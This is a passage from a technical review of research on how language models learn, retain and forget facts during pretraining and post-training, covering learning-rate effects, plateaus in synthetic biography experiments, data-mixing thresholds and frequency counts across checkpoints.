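The number of training steps predicted forgetting much less well than Λ did. In a later round, the model trained for 5,900 more steps after seeing some pairs, but Λ was only 0.30 because the learning rate was falling. The model remembered these pairs as well as pairs it had seen later. Xu and colleagues also trained models with half to four times the usual batch size, scaling the learning rate to match, and the share of the gain that remained at a given Λ was nearly the same.

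This fits the OLMo result. When the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the second half of the steps contributes only a quarter of the summed learning rate. For a document seen at step 2,000, Λ is about 0.75 over the rest of the stage, and 87% of that has accumulated by step 16,000. Little forgetting should therefore happen in the last third of the stage.

The thresholds don't transfer between the search model and OLMo. At a Λ of 0.75, the search model would have forgotten a pair long before, while OLMo kept about a fifth of the measured gain on its documents. The search model had a different task and a pass-or-fail test, and a pair can drop out of the top ten while the model still gives it more probability than before training.

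Xu and colleagues argue that Λ also explains the forgetting that Chang, Park and colleagues observed, both its slowing at low learning rates and the shape of its curve. Their argument is convincing for the slowing but not for the shape. When the learning rate is nearly constant, Λ is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so using it rescales the horizontal axis but doesn't explain why the curve is logarithmic.

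Xu and colleagues used no weight decay, so all the forgetting in their model came from later updates. Weight decay can't explain much of the forgetting in OLMo either. With Banaei and colleagues' settings, weight decay shrinks the direct contribution of an early update by less than 9% over the whole stage, but the effect of the earliest documents fell by 79%.

The learning rate also affects how much a model initially learns from an exposure. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of a training round with the same data and almost the same Λ after the exposures they examined. Accuracy on the pairs seen in those exposures rose by 6.2 percentage points when the exposures came at 79% of the peak learning rate, and by 0.3 points when they came at 35%. The best time for an exposure is therefore late enough for the model to keep what it learns, but before the learning rate gets too low for it to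 learn much.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, base a forecast on this trade-off. They measure a finished model's loss on each of its training batches, in training order, and look for the point where the loss is lowest. That point comes shortly before the end of training if the learning rate falls to zero, but if the rate drops suddenly after 70% of the run, it comes before the drop.

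They predict the drop in loss at each point as

√c × f^m

where f is the fraction of training completed and c is the weight that the update at that point still has in the final parameters, which depends only on the learning rate and weight decay. The exponent m allows for early updates losing their effect as the rest of the model changes. After fitting the rule for m on models with 111 million parameters, Bergsma and colleagues predicted the shape of the curve for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, with correlations of about 0.98.

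A developer can make this forecast before the run starts and use it to decide where to put the most valuable data. In a test with ten otherwise identical models, the one that trained on extra computer code at the predicted best time predicted code best. Bergsma and colleagues also use the method to explain why Meta's largest Llama 3 model gained nothing from a final phase that included math practice problems. That phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero. But the forecast covers averages over whole batches and doesn't predict which documents the model will remember.

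### Repeated copies

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times:

| Copies | Effect at the end (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 |

The effect is almost exactly proportional to the number of copies. After 32 copies, a typical token is about twice as probable as it would otherwise be. There is no sign yet of this growth slowing, though it must eventually, since no probability can exceed 100%. The figures for repeated papers are less certain than those in the first row, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level except the highest, which had 40.

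Early and late exposures have nearly the same effect by the end of training, which helps explain the straight line. If the effects of the copies also add up, only the number of copies matters. Under a different learning-rate schedule, their timing could matter too.

Spacing made little difference. Papers with four copies packed into 1% of the stage ended at 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for papers with four copies spread more widely. Bordt and colleagues found a clearer advantage for spreading, but they compared it with concentrating copies near the end of training. Neither these papers nor the others can be used to test for a learnability threshold, because the stage is shorter than the 25,000 steps at which the logarithmic curve reaches zero.

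### Gains on documents the model never saw

The held-out arXiv papers became more likely too, by 0.0421 nats per token compared with the control. A paper inserted once into training gained about 0.065 in total, and almost two-thirds of that came from the general improvement on arXiv papers. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066.

The other inserted documents are the most likely cause, since arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text. Banaei and colleagues can't rule out that small differences in hardware and software between their run and Ai2's also contributed, but the effect is unlikely to be large. Two of Ai2's own runs, which used different data orders and different numbers of processors, differed by only 0.0001 on average on documents that neither had seen.

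A model can get much better at predicting a document by training only on similar documents, which complicates any forecast that counts mentions. A count of exact copies misses this learning. A comparison without matched partners attributes the whole gain to the document itself, which for arXiv papers would make one exposure look almost three times as effective as it was.

### After post-training

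Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe. The effect of a single exposure fell to 70% of its earlier value after the models were trained on example conversations. It rose to 90% after they were trained to favor better answers over worse ones, and was 89% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

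Forgetting can't explain the recovery, because a forgetting curve can't rise without a new exposure. Preference training seems to have widened the differences between the two models in general, since the spread of the effect grew even more than its average. Relative to that spread, 77% of the original effect remained after the full recipe.

The average effect survived post-training, but the correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. A document that had an unusually strong effect on the pretrained model may have an ordinary one on the assistant.

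### A more likely document is not a known fact

None of these measurements tests whether the model can answer a question about a document. The score is an average over every token, including common words, formulas and stock phrases. A gain of 22 nats on a 1,000-token paper raises the average equally whether it is spread over the whole text or concentrated on a few names and numbers. If it is spread over the whole text, the model may not have learned any of the paper's facts.

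Much of the gain seems to depend on the exact form of the text. In one of the smaller experiments, Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers as LaTeX source code, then scored the same papers as text extracted from the PDF. Only about 35% of the effect carried over (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%). The words are largely the same in both versions, so a question in entirely new wording might benefit even less.

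The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be used to forecast when a model will forget a fact. The effect of the learning rate probably does apply to facts, since Chang, Park and colleagues also found slower forgetting at lower learning rates when they tested facts directly. But whether the correct answer remains the most likely one also depends on how likely the wrong answers are, which document likelihood doesn't measure.

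## Artificial data: plateaus, skewed frequencies and shortcuts

A model can partly predict most tokens in a real document from grammar, topic or other documents, so it is hard to tell how much it has learned about the facts in the document. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. If they make up people and choose their birthplaces at random, a model can reliably predict a person's birthplace only if it has learned it. Experiments of this kind show that the number of times a model sees a fact is not enough to determine when it will learn that fact, because the timing also depends on the other facts in the corpus and how often they appear.

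### A population of invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, gave each invented person a unique name and six random attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, the model trains on 20 templates and is tested on the other five, so it can't pass by reproducing a training sentence. Every sentence gives the name and the kind of attribute before the value, so predicting the value tests recall.

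In the standard run, a transformer with 44 million parameters trained for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 people, with 128 biographies per step. Each person therefore appeared about 32 times, or once every 500 steps.

The team compared the model's loss on the attribute values with a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the loss from predicting values by their overall frequency, without any information about the individual. With 100 possible majors, for example, the baseline for majors is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A loss below this baseline means that the model has learned something about particular people.

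### Three phases

The model learned in three phases:

- In a very short first phase, it learned which values are possible and how common they are, and its loss fell to the baseline.
- The loss then stayed at the baseline, with accuracy near zero. On this plateau, the model could tell that a city should come next but not which city belonged to which person.
- Finally, the loss fell again as the model learned about individuals.

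The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, in populations of 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so each person appeared roughly the same number of times before the plateau ended. This agrees with the 1/frequency law. It also makes sense statistically, because a person has to appear more than once before a model can learn that the birthplace belongs to that person.

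The toy model behind that law treats every fact separately, but here the facts stayed unlearned over the same stretch of training. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't show whether the model is about to learn thousands of facts or none.

The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network. The length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

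### What forms during the plateau

Earlier research on trained transformers suggests that they recall a fact in three steps. Attention in the first layer combines the parts of the name, the feed-forward layers look up what the model has stored under that name, and attention in a late layer moves the result to the position where the model predicts the answer. Without the third step, the error in predicting "Shanghai" spreads over all the earlier words instead of concentrating on the name, so the feed-forward layers learn very slowly.

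Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a model from scratch while forcing it to use the attention patterns of a reference model. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words that indicate the kind of attribute and little to the name. Those words are enough for learning the common values.

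During the plateau, attention to the name rose while accuracy stayed near zero. A developer could use this rise as an early sign that recall is coming, but would first have to work out which attention pattern the task needs.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found the same plateau in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 100,000 invented people. They attribute the plateau to frequency. The words of a template appear in many people's biographies, so the model learns what those words predict long before it learns what the rarer names predict. During the plateau, the model's answers to a given template varied less from person to person than they did later.

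Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derive the length of such a plateau for a simpler task, in which only one of T tokens matters. Let w measure how well the model has learned what to do with that token, and let a be the extra attention score the token receives. Near the start of training,

dw/dt = (1 + a)/τ and da/dt = w/τ, with τ = T√d

where d is the number of dimensions used to represent each token. If both start at zero, the solution is w = sinh(t/τ) and a = cosh(t/τ) − 1. At t = 0.1τ, w has reached 0.1 but a only 0.005. Each then speeds up the growth of the other, so a long flat stretch ends in rapid improvement.

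In simulations, the plateau grew almost exactly in proportion to T√d, and repeating the relevant token B times in the same text shortened it by a factor of about B. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, the plateau instead grew as T^0.8 and d^1.29. The theory therefore gets the direction of these effects right, but developers can't rely on its exponents. It also suggests that, until recall has formed, a model learns more from a passage that keeps repeating a person's name than from a long one that gives the name once, although both count as one exposure.

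### Skewed frequencies

Some people come up more often than others in real text. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues chose the person at rank i with probability proportional to i^(−α). All people are equally common when α = 0, and frequencies follow Zipf's law when α = 1. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. The model can develop its recall circuit on the most common people and then use it for everyone else. The plateau grew longer again with a stronger skew, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

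The cost falls on the rare people. The table gives the expected number of biographies per person in a standard run, calculated from the formula:

| Rank of the person | α = 0 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 9,900 | 49,600 | 175,900 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 157 | 197 | 176 |
| 32,000 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 5.5 |
| 64,000 | 32 | 13 | 7 | 2.7 |

Zucchet and colleagues argue that the finished model doesn't retain what it saw before the end of the plateau, so only later exposures count. With α = 0.6, the rarest person has 13 exposures, compared with 32 under equal frequencies. Even if the skew removed the plateau entirely, this person would benefit only if the equal-frequency plateau took up more than about 60% of the run. For the person at rank 32,000, the break-even point is about 39%. The experiments fit this reasoning, since the best α for the final loss was higher in shorter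 runs and in larger populations.

Changing the frequencies during the run avoids part of the trade-off. When the team trained a model on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally, it reached 94.9% accuracy on 128,000 people in 16,000 steps. To check whether leaving some people out would work as well, the team trained another model on only 83,000. It reached 97.7% accuracy on those people, equivalent to 63.3% across all 128,000. A model can therefore be more likely to learn about one person than another with the same number of exposures, depending on which people it was trained on first.

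### Confident errors and new people

During the plateau, the model assigned the same probabilities to possible birthplaces for everyone, which was the best it could do for people who weren't in the training data. Soon after the plateau ended, its loss on 16,000 such people rose above the baseline because it had started to give high probabilities to specific wrong answers. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data, so confidence is some evidence, but not proof, that a model has learned a fact.

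Zucchet and colleagues then trained the finished model only on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop.

The attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network without attention showed the same collapse, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Further training on rare people from the original population raised accuracy on 120,000 of them from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no such collapse.

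The same problem occurs in models trained on real text. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new ones. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable. A penalty for changing the model's output probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points and barely affected how many new facts the model learned.

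The kind of new fact affected forgetting more than the number did. Facts about invented places with realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, but even a million facts about random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42", caused almost none. How long a model retains a fact therefore depends partly on how similar the later training material is to that fact. Forgetting curves based on steps or summed learning rates don't account for this similarity.

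### When facts are a small share of the text

Zucchet and colleagues' models read nothing but biographies. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained 70-million-parameter Pythia models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture:

| Biographies as a share of the training text | Accuracy |
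|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When biographies made up a small share of the training data, more training didn't help. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Zucchet and colleagues' smaller model, by contrast, learned nearly everything about 83,000 people from about 25 biographies of each person. A developer therefore needs to know what else is in the corpus to judge whether 3,000 exposures are enough.

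The 1/frequency law also fails here at low shares. Above a share of 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy was proportional to 1 divided by the share, but below that it rose much faster as the share fell. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. Suppose that a model with capacity M has a loss on web text of C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. An extra unit of capacity lowers this loss by αA·M^(−α−1). Spending the unit on facts instead lowers the loss on biographies by p, the frequency of each fact among the biographies. If biographies make up a share r of the text, the facts are worth learning only when

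r·p > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1)

All the facts are equally common, so they pass this threshold together. When r is small, the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). From the loss on web text, the team predicted that α+1 would be 1.283, and they measured 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

They found a similar power law for real facts in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact is. The slope differed between families, so the threshold for one family doesn't give the threshold for another.

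Forgetting could also produce a threshold, as Chang, Park and colleagues proposed. Each biography is about 100 tokens long, so it reappeared about every 160 million tokens when biographies made up 20% of the training data, and about every 107 million when they made up 30%. The model may have forgotten everything it learned from a biography during the longer gap. Gu and colleagues' theory describes an ideally trained model and doesn't include forgetting. Their experiment is strong evidence for a threshold in small models but doesn't show what causes it.

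Both explanations predict that discarding some facts can help a model learn, because the remaining ones appear more often. When Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy was near zero. Keeping a random 56% of the biographies raised accuracy to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. A small difference in the data can determine whether a model learns hundreds of thousands of facts, and we may learn little about a larger model by testing a small one.

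The threshold is probably this sharp only because the biographies are so uniform. Facts in a real collection such as Wikipedia differ in frequency and difficulty, so they would pass their thresholds at different points and the total would rise more smoothly.

### Shortcuts before the right answer

A model can also answer a factual question correctly without using the fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but OLMo 2's training corpus mentions France three times as often. A model might choose the country mentioned more often in its training data, the one in a particular position in the question, or the one that is larger.

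To tell these apart, the team fitted a logistic regression at each checkpoint to predict the model's choices, whether right or wrong:

P(model chooses A) = σ(b + w₁·log(mentions of A / mentions of B) + w₂·log(area of A / area of B))

Here A is the country named first, σ converts any number into a probability, and the mentions are those up to that checkpoint. The team asked about every pair in both orders, so the constant b captures a preference for the first or second position. They then removed one term at a time and used the drop in the regression's accuracy to measure how much that term explained.

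They trained models with 163 million parameters twice on about a billion tokens of OLMo 2's corpus, replacing a small share with sentences that state correct comparisons:

| Share of comparison sentences | Tokens of them per pass | What the model's choices followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Frequency, then position |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | 1 million | Frequency, then position, then area from about step 2,500 |
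| 1% | 10 million | Frequency, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000 in all four cases. The models started to use the areas only when the density of comparison sentences passed a critical level, somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1%. At 1%, they also used the areas for pairs of countries that the team had left out of the comparison sentences, so they hadn't merely memorized the answers.

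It is unclear whether density itself matters, because all the runs had the same length, so the models with a lower density also saw fewer comparisons in total. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, the 0.01% mixture contains about 5,000 comparisons, fewer than the number of possible pairs. A longer run at the same density might have been enough. Gu and colleagues ruled this out for biographies at a 20% share, but Chan and colleagues didn't run the equivalent test.

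Choosing the more familiar country is a useful shortcut because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales). When the team selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. This selection also changed the text's topics, which may explain part of the effect.

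The correlation also makes the phases harder to measure. If the regression omits the frequency term, the area term can partly replace it, and vice versa. Position has no such substitute, because each pair appears in both orders. The method may therefore overstate the position phase relative to the other two.

The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models trained without added comparisons. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models remained in the position phase. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use the areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Chan and colleagues tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, asking for the larger item in some questions and the smaller in others. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine cases where the correct answer was the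 smaller item, even though choosing the more familiar item is usually wrong there.

Some comparisons lacked some phases, but the phases that appeared mostly came in the same order. Small artificial experiments can therefore help forecast the order in which a large model adopts strategies, but not when it adopts each one.

### Invented sentences and real text

The wording in these experiments is much more regular than in real text. Zucchet and colleagues repeat the full name in every sentence, whereas a real article may name a person once and then write "she" or "the physicist". The number of wordings alone can determine whether a model appears to know a fact. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia on either one or five biographies per person. On the training texts, it predicted the first token of about 95% of the answers correctly in both cases. On new wordings, its accuracy was 95% after training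 on five biographies but only 15% after training on one.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) found in *Facts in Stats* that varying a fact's wording also changes when models learn it. They trained tiny transformers on 100 invented facts, each a pair of tokens placed in up to nine of ten random patterns. Facts that appeared in more patterns generally took longer to learn in those patterns. But with too few patterns, some models never learned to recall the facts in new ones, however long they trained. A forecaster who counts exposures but ignores wording could therefore predict learning too early or too late, depending on the test. Real paraphrases also vary in length, clarity and accuracy in ways that no set of templates reproduces.

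The long shared plateau may be partly an effect of training from scratch on a single task. In real pretraining, a model can develop its recall circuit early, on famous people and places, and then use it for rare ones. This would explain why Chang, Park and colleagues saw gains from the first exposure when they inserted invented facts into OLMo models that had already been trained on at least 170 billion tokens. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* notes that studies disagree about whether models learn facts gradually or suddenly, and this difference in starting point may account for some of the disagreement. A model could still plateau late in real pretraining on a kind of question that needs a new circuit.

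## Real facts tracked across checkpoints: what frequency explains and what it misses

Researchers who train models on invented facts know exactly how often a model has seen each one. For real facts, they have to estimate this from the corpus, and a bad estimate can hide an effect of frequency. When the counts are good, frequency explains much of the difference between groups of facts, but it is much less useful for predicting which individual facts a model will get right or later forget.

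### How to count a fact

The easiest measure of a fact's frequency is the number of views of its subject's Wikipedia page, but this reflects how often people read the page rather than how often the fact appears in the training text. It also gives every fact about the subject the same value. For example, the fact that the American football player Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills gets the same value as the fact of where he was born.

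Searching the corpus for names measures the training text directly, but names are ambiguous. "Buffalo" can mean the team, a city or an animal, and an article may also call the team "the Bills" or "the team". Gottesman and colleagues tested name searches on 1,000 people, places and things from Wikipedia. When they retrieved many passages for each official name, 84% of the passages mentioned the right one. Ignoring capitalization and adding nicknames lowered this to 27%. Name searches also missed many mentions, and for some moderately common names they found nothing.

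The labels in LMEnt stayed above 97%. They combine Wikipedia's own links with a program that matches names to people, places and things, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. With these labels, Gottesman and colleagues could count the passages that mention both Allen and the Bills. This kind of count tracked the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter model best of the measures they compared, ahead of page views and separate counts of the subject or the answer. It was also the best measure for three models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

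A famous subject can have obscure facts. LMEnt's best model gets few of PopQA's mostly obscure questions right, but it correctly answers 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in the training data.

Passages can also be too long a unit for counting. Training programs often cut documents into pieces, and the model can't connect a name in one piece with an answer in the next. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted such pairs within the exact sequences that OLMo models trained on, about 2 trillion tokens. Counts from whole documents were only about 6% too high, so counting by document, which takes less computation, is usually good enough.

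Even an exact count of how often two names appear together doesn't show whether the passages state the fact. "Paris" and "France" appear together in sentences about capitals, football and weather, and the count is the same whether the question is about France's capital or its largest city.

Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate frequencies from the model itself, for use when the training data is secret. They fitted a regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, an older open model. Its estimate of how often an answer appears was within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. But estimates for the same answer could vary widely depending on the fact used. The method estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when given Prince William and his mother, and 131 when given Prince Harry and his mother. The true number was 27,094. The method was also hardly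 better than guessing the average at estimating how often a subject and its answer appear together, which is the count that matters most here.

### The same count early and late in training

If exposures matter more than training time, a model should need about as many exposures early in a run as late. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence for this at the level of whole relations, such as the capitals of countries or the instruments musicians play.

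For each relation, they looked for a single linear map, made up of a matrix and a constant, that turns the model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. For instruments, the map turns "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". They tested the map by using it to edit the representation of Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead. The map's score is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer.

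Relations scored above 90% when their subjects and answers appeared together often enough, which on average meant about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and about 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter one. A relation that had passed this threshold by the first checkpoint tested, at 41 billion tokens, very likely already had a good map. This threshold is a total count, whereas the learnability threshold that Chang, Park and colleagues proposed is a gap between exposures.

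Joint appearances had a correlation of 0.82 with the map's score, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject and 0.59 for counts of the answer. The correlation between joint appearances and accuracy was 0.74. These figures are averages over about two dozen relations, so we can't use them to tell when a model learned any one fact.

Stars and their constellations are one exception. They appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the 7-billion-parameter model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples. The map for this relation scored only 44%, so the model must have some other way of answering, which nobody has identified.

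### Facts gained and lost

A model's accuracy can stay steady while many of its individual answers change. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) expresses the change in accuracy as the share of questions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. A gain of 3 percentage points could mean that 3% of answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, or that 20% went from wrong to right and 17% went from right to wrong.

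Gottesman and colleagues separated the two for their 1-billion-parameter model. They tested it every 20,000 steps and grouped the facts that had come up since the previous test by how many passages in that interval mentioned both the subject and the answer.

The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. Summed over the intervals, it forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 mentions and learned 8% of those with one to ten. The 8% is less surprising given that each count covers only one interval. A fact mentioned five times in 20,000 steps may have been mentioned another fifteen times earlier.

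Some of these gains and losses may come only from a change in the model's default guess. If a model answers "France" whenever it doesn't know which country a place is in, and later switches to "United States", every obscure American town in the test counts as learned and every obscure French one as forgotten. A model can only forget an answer it previously got right, so forgetting is also necessarily rarer among facts it seldom knows. Comparing these facts with similar ones that didn't appear in training during the same interval would show how much of the change comes from the exposures.

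Timing also varied between relations. The model learned the most facts about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000, and the most about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000. A forecast based on one relation could therefore be off by tens of thousands of steps for another.

Over all relations, the model learned the most in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. Xu and colleagues found that exposures at a low learning rate teach a model little, so this improvement may have come from earlier exposures. Smaller updates disturb old memories less, which may have let earlier gains accumulate until the right answers ranked first. Gottesman and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would require a second run with the same data and a different learning rate schedule.

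It may also matter whether a passage names the subject and answer explicitly or uses words such as "he" or "the 47th president". Among facts with more than 1,000 mentions, those the model got right had a larger share of training steps with explicit names for both. The difference was small for facts with 10 to 1,000 mentions, and there was none for the rarest facts because their passages always used explicit names.

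In a longer run of the same model, Gottesman and colleagues also counted how often each answer switched between right and wrong over six checkpoints. They then put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked for the capital. The final model was more likely to repeat the false answer for facts whose answers had switched more often. Frequent switching therefore seems to be a sign that the right answer has only a small lead, and developers could use it to find facts the model is at risk of losing.

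### The Eiffel Tower in three small models

Okada and colleagues tracked one such fact by giving Pythia models the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" at a series of checkpoints. The 160-million-parameter model ranked "Paris" first at step 32,000, but by the end of training, at step 143,000, "Paris" had fallen to third place with a probability of 2.2%. A developer who stopped testing at step 32,000 would have recorded the fact as learned.

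The models with 14 and 70 million parameters never ranked "Paris" first, but a larger model didn't always learn a fact sooner. "Tokyo" first became the top answer for the capital of Japan at step 72,000 in the smallest model, step 8,000 in the middle one and step 32,000 in the largest. All three trained on the same text in the same order, so fact frequency can't explain the differences between them.

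"Paris" may have kept most of its gain in log-probability but fallen in rank because other words became more likely, as happened with the facts that a model could no longer produce in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*

Sometimes a model's overall behavior changes, rather than its memory of one fact. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training (2026)* reports that checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, another family of open models, switch between kinds of behavior during pretraining, such as giving true answers and giving answers that merely sound true. In the paper's tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model generalized better at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion. If many unrelated facts disappear at the same checkpoint and return at the next, such a change is a better explanation than forgetting.

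### One set of facts in twelve languages

The same fact appears in a pretraining corpus more often in some languages than in others. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this variation to study the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which trained mostly on English. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages at checkpoints up to step 400,000, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. They measured a fact's frequency in each language by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its answer in that language.

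In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy by step 50,000, an eighth of the way through the period, and hardly improved after that. The list is mostly capitals, continents, languages and religions, so the early plateau is weak evidence about how models learn obscure facts.

Across all languages, the share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of frequency. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but reached 0.95 by step 30,000 and was 0.93 at step 400,000. These high correlations can make frequency seem more decisive than it is, because they use the share of correct answers at each level of frequency, which averages out differences between individual facts. Pooling the languages probably also raises the correlation, because English facts are more common and the model is better at processing English questions.

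Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested how well frequency predicts individual facts. For each language, they chose the cutoff that worked best and predicted that the model would get every fact above it right and every fact below it wrong. They call frequency a strong predictor because this was correct for 60% to 84% of facts. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who ignores frequency and makes the same prediction for every fact, "right" in languages where the model is mostly right and "wrong" elsewhere. This can be calculated from their results without the facts whose names are spelled identically in several languages:

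| Language | Frequency cutoff | Same prediction for every fact |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Spanish | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| French | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Russian | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Chinese | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Greek | 83.5% | 83.4% |

The cutoff adds about five percentage points in Spanish, two in French and about one or less in the other languages. In English, 156 of the 167 facts the model got wrong were above the cutoff, so something other than rarity must explain most of its mistakes. In Greek, almost every fact was below the cutoff, including 190 of the 194 the model got right.

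Frequency does matter. In Russian, the model was almost always right about facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, but few facts on the list were that common. A single cutoff also ignores how far a fact's count is above or below it. Still, a developer who wants to know which facts a model has learned needs more than the document count.

Transfer between languages may explain some of what frequency does not. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that the model got many rare facts right in other languages because it had learned them in English and transferred them. As evidence, they compared the model's internal representations of each question and its English translation. From about step 50,000, the two were more similar for rare facts the model got right than for those it got wrong.

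Transfer is a plausible explanation, but guessing may account for part of the result. The successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where a model can often be right without knowing the fact. Similarity to English wasn't sufficient for a correct answer either, because the representations of questions the model answered incorrectly also moved closer to English over time, without the answers improving.

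Where facts transfer between languages, a count in one language underestimates the relevant exposures. Shared spelling inflates counts. "Paris" and "France" are spelled the same in English and French, so a French count includes English documents. Removing facts with shared spellings barely changed most of the cutoffs.

### Updating what a model already knows

Researchers can also follow real facts by training a finished model on newer text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (January 2026) describes an experiment that used the latest versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia articles from OLMo's training data. The experiment covers 100 people and places, with ten questions about each, and partly concerns how common each was in the original corpus. A person or place counted as learned when the answers contained, on average, at least 60% of the expected words.

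The loss fell steadily during training, but knowledge did not keep rising. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average score peaked at 49% after the second pass through the articles and then declined. Frequently mentioned people and places repeatedly rose above and fell below the 60% threshold, while rarely mentioned ones seldom reached it.

The average scores don't show the same weakness for rare subjects. This table compares each model before training with its best checkpoint, and with the original model when the right article was in the prompt:

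| Model | Subjects | Before | Best checkpoint | Article in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Common | 49% | 56% | 64% |
| OLMo 7B | Rare | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| Llama 8B | Common | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 8B | Rare | 44% | 47% | 70% |
| Llama 1B | Common | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Llama 1B | Rare | 22% | 33% | 58% |

At these checkpoints, scores for rare subjects had risen about as much as scores for common ones. The rare subjects started much lower, so a similar gain left most of them below 60%. The threshold therefore explains at least part of the apparent difference in learning. The questions about rare subjects weren't much harder, since models given the article did nearly as well on them as on questions about common subjects, or better (last column).

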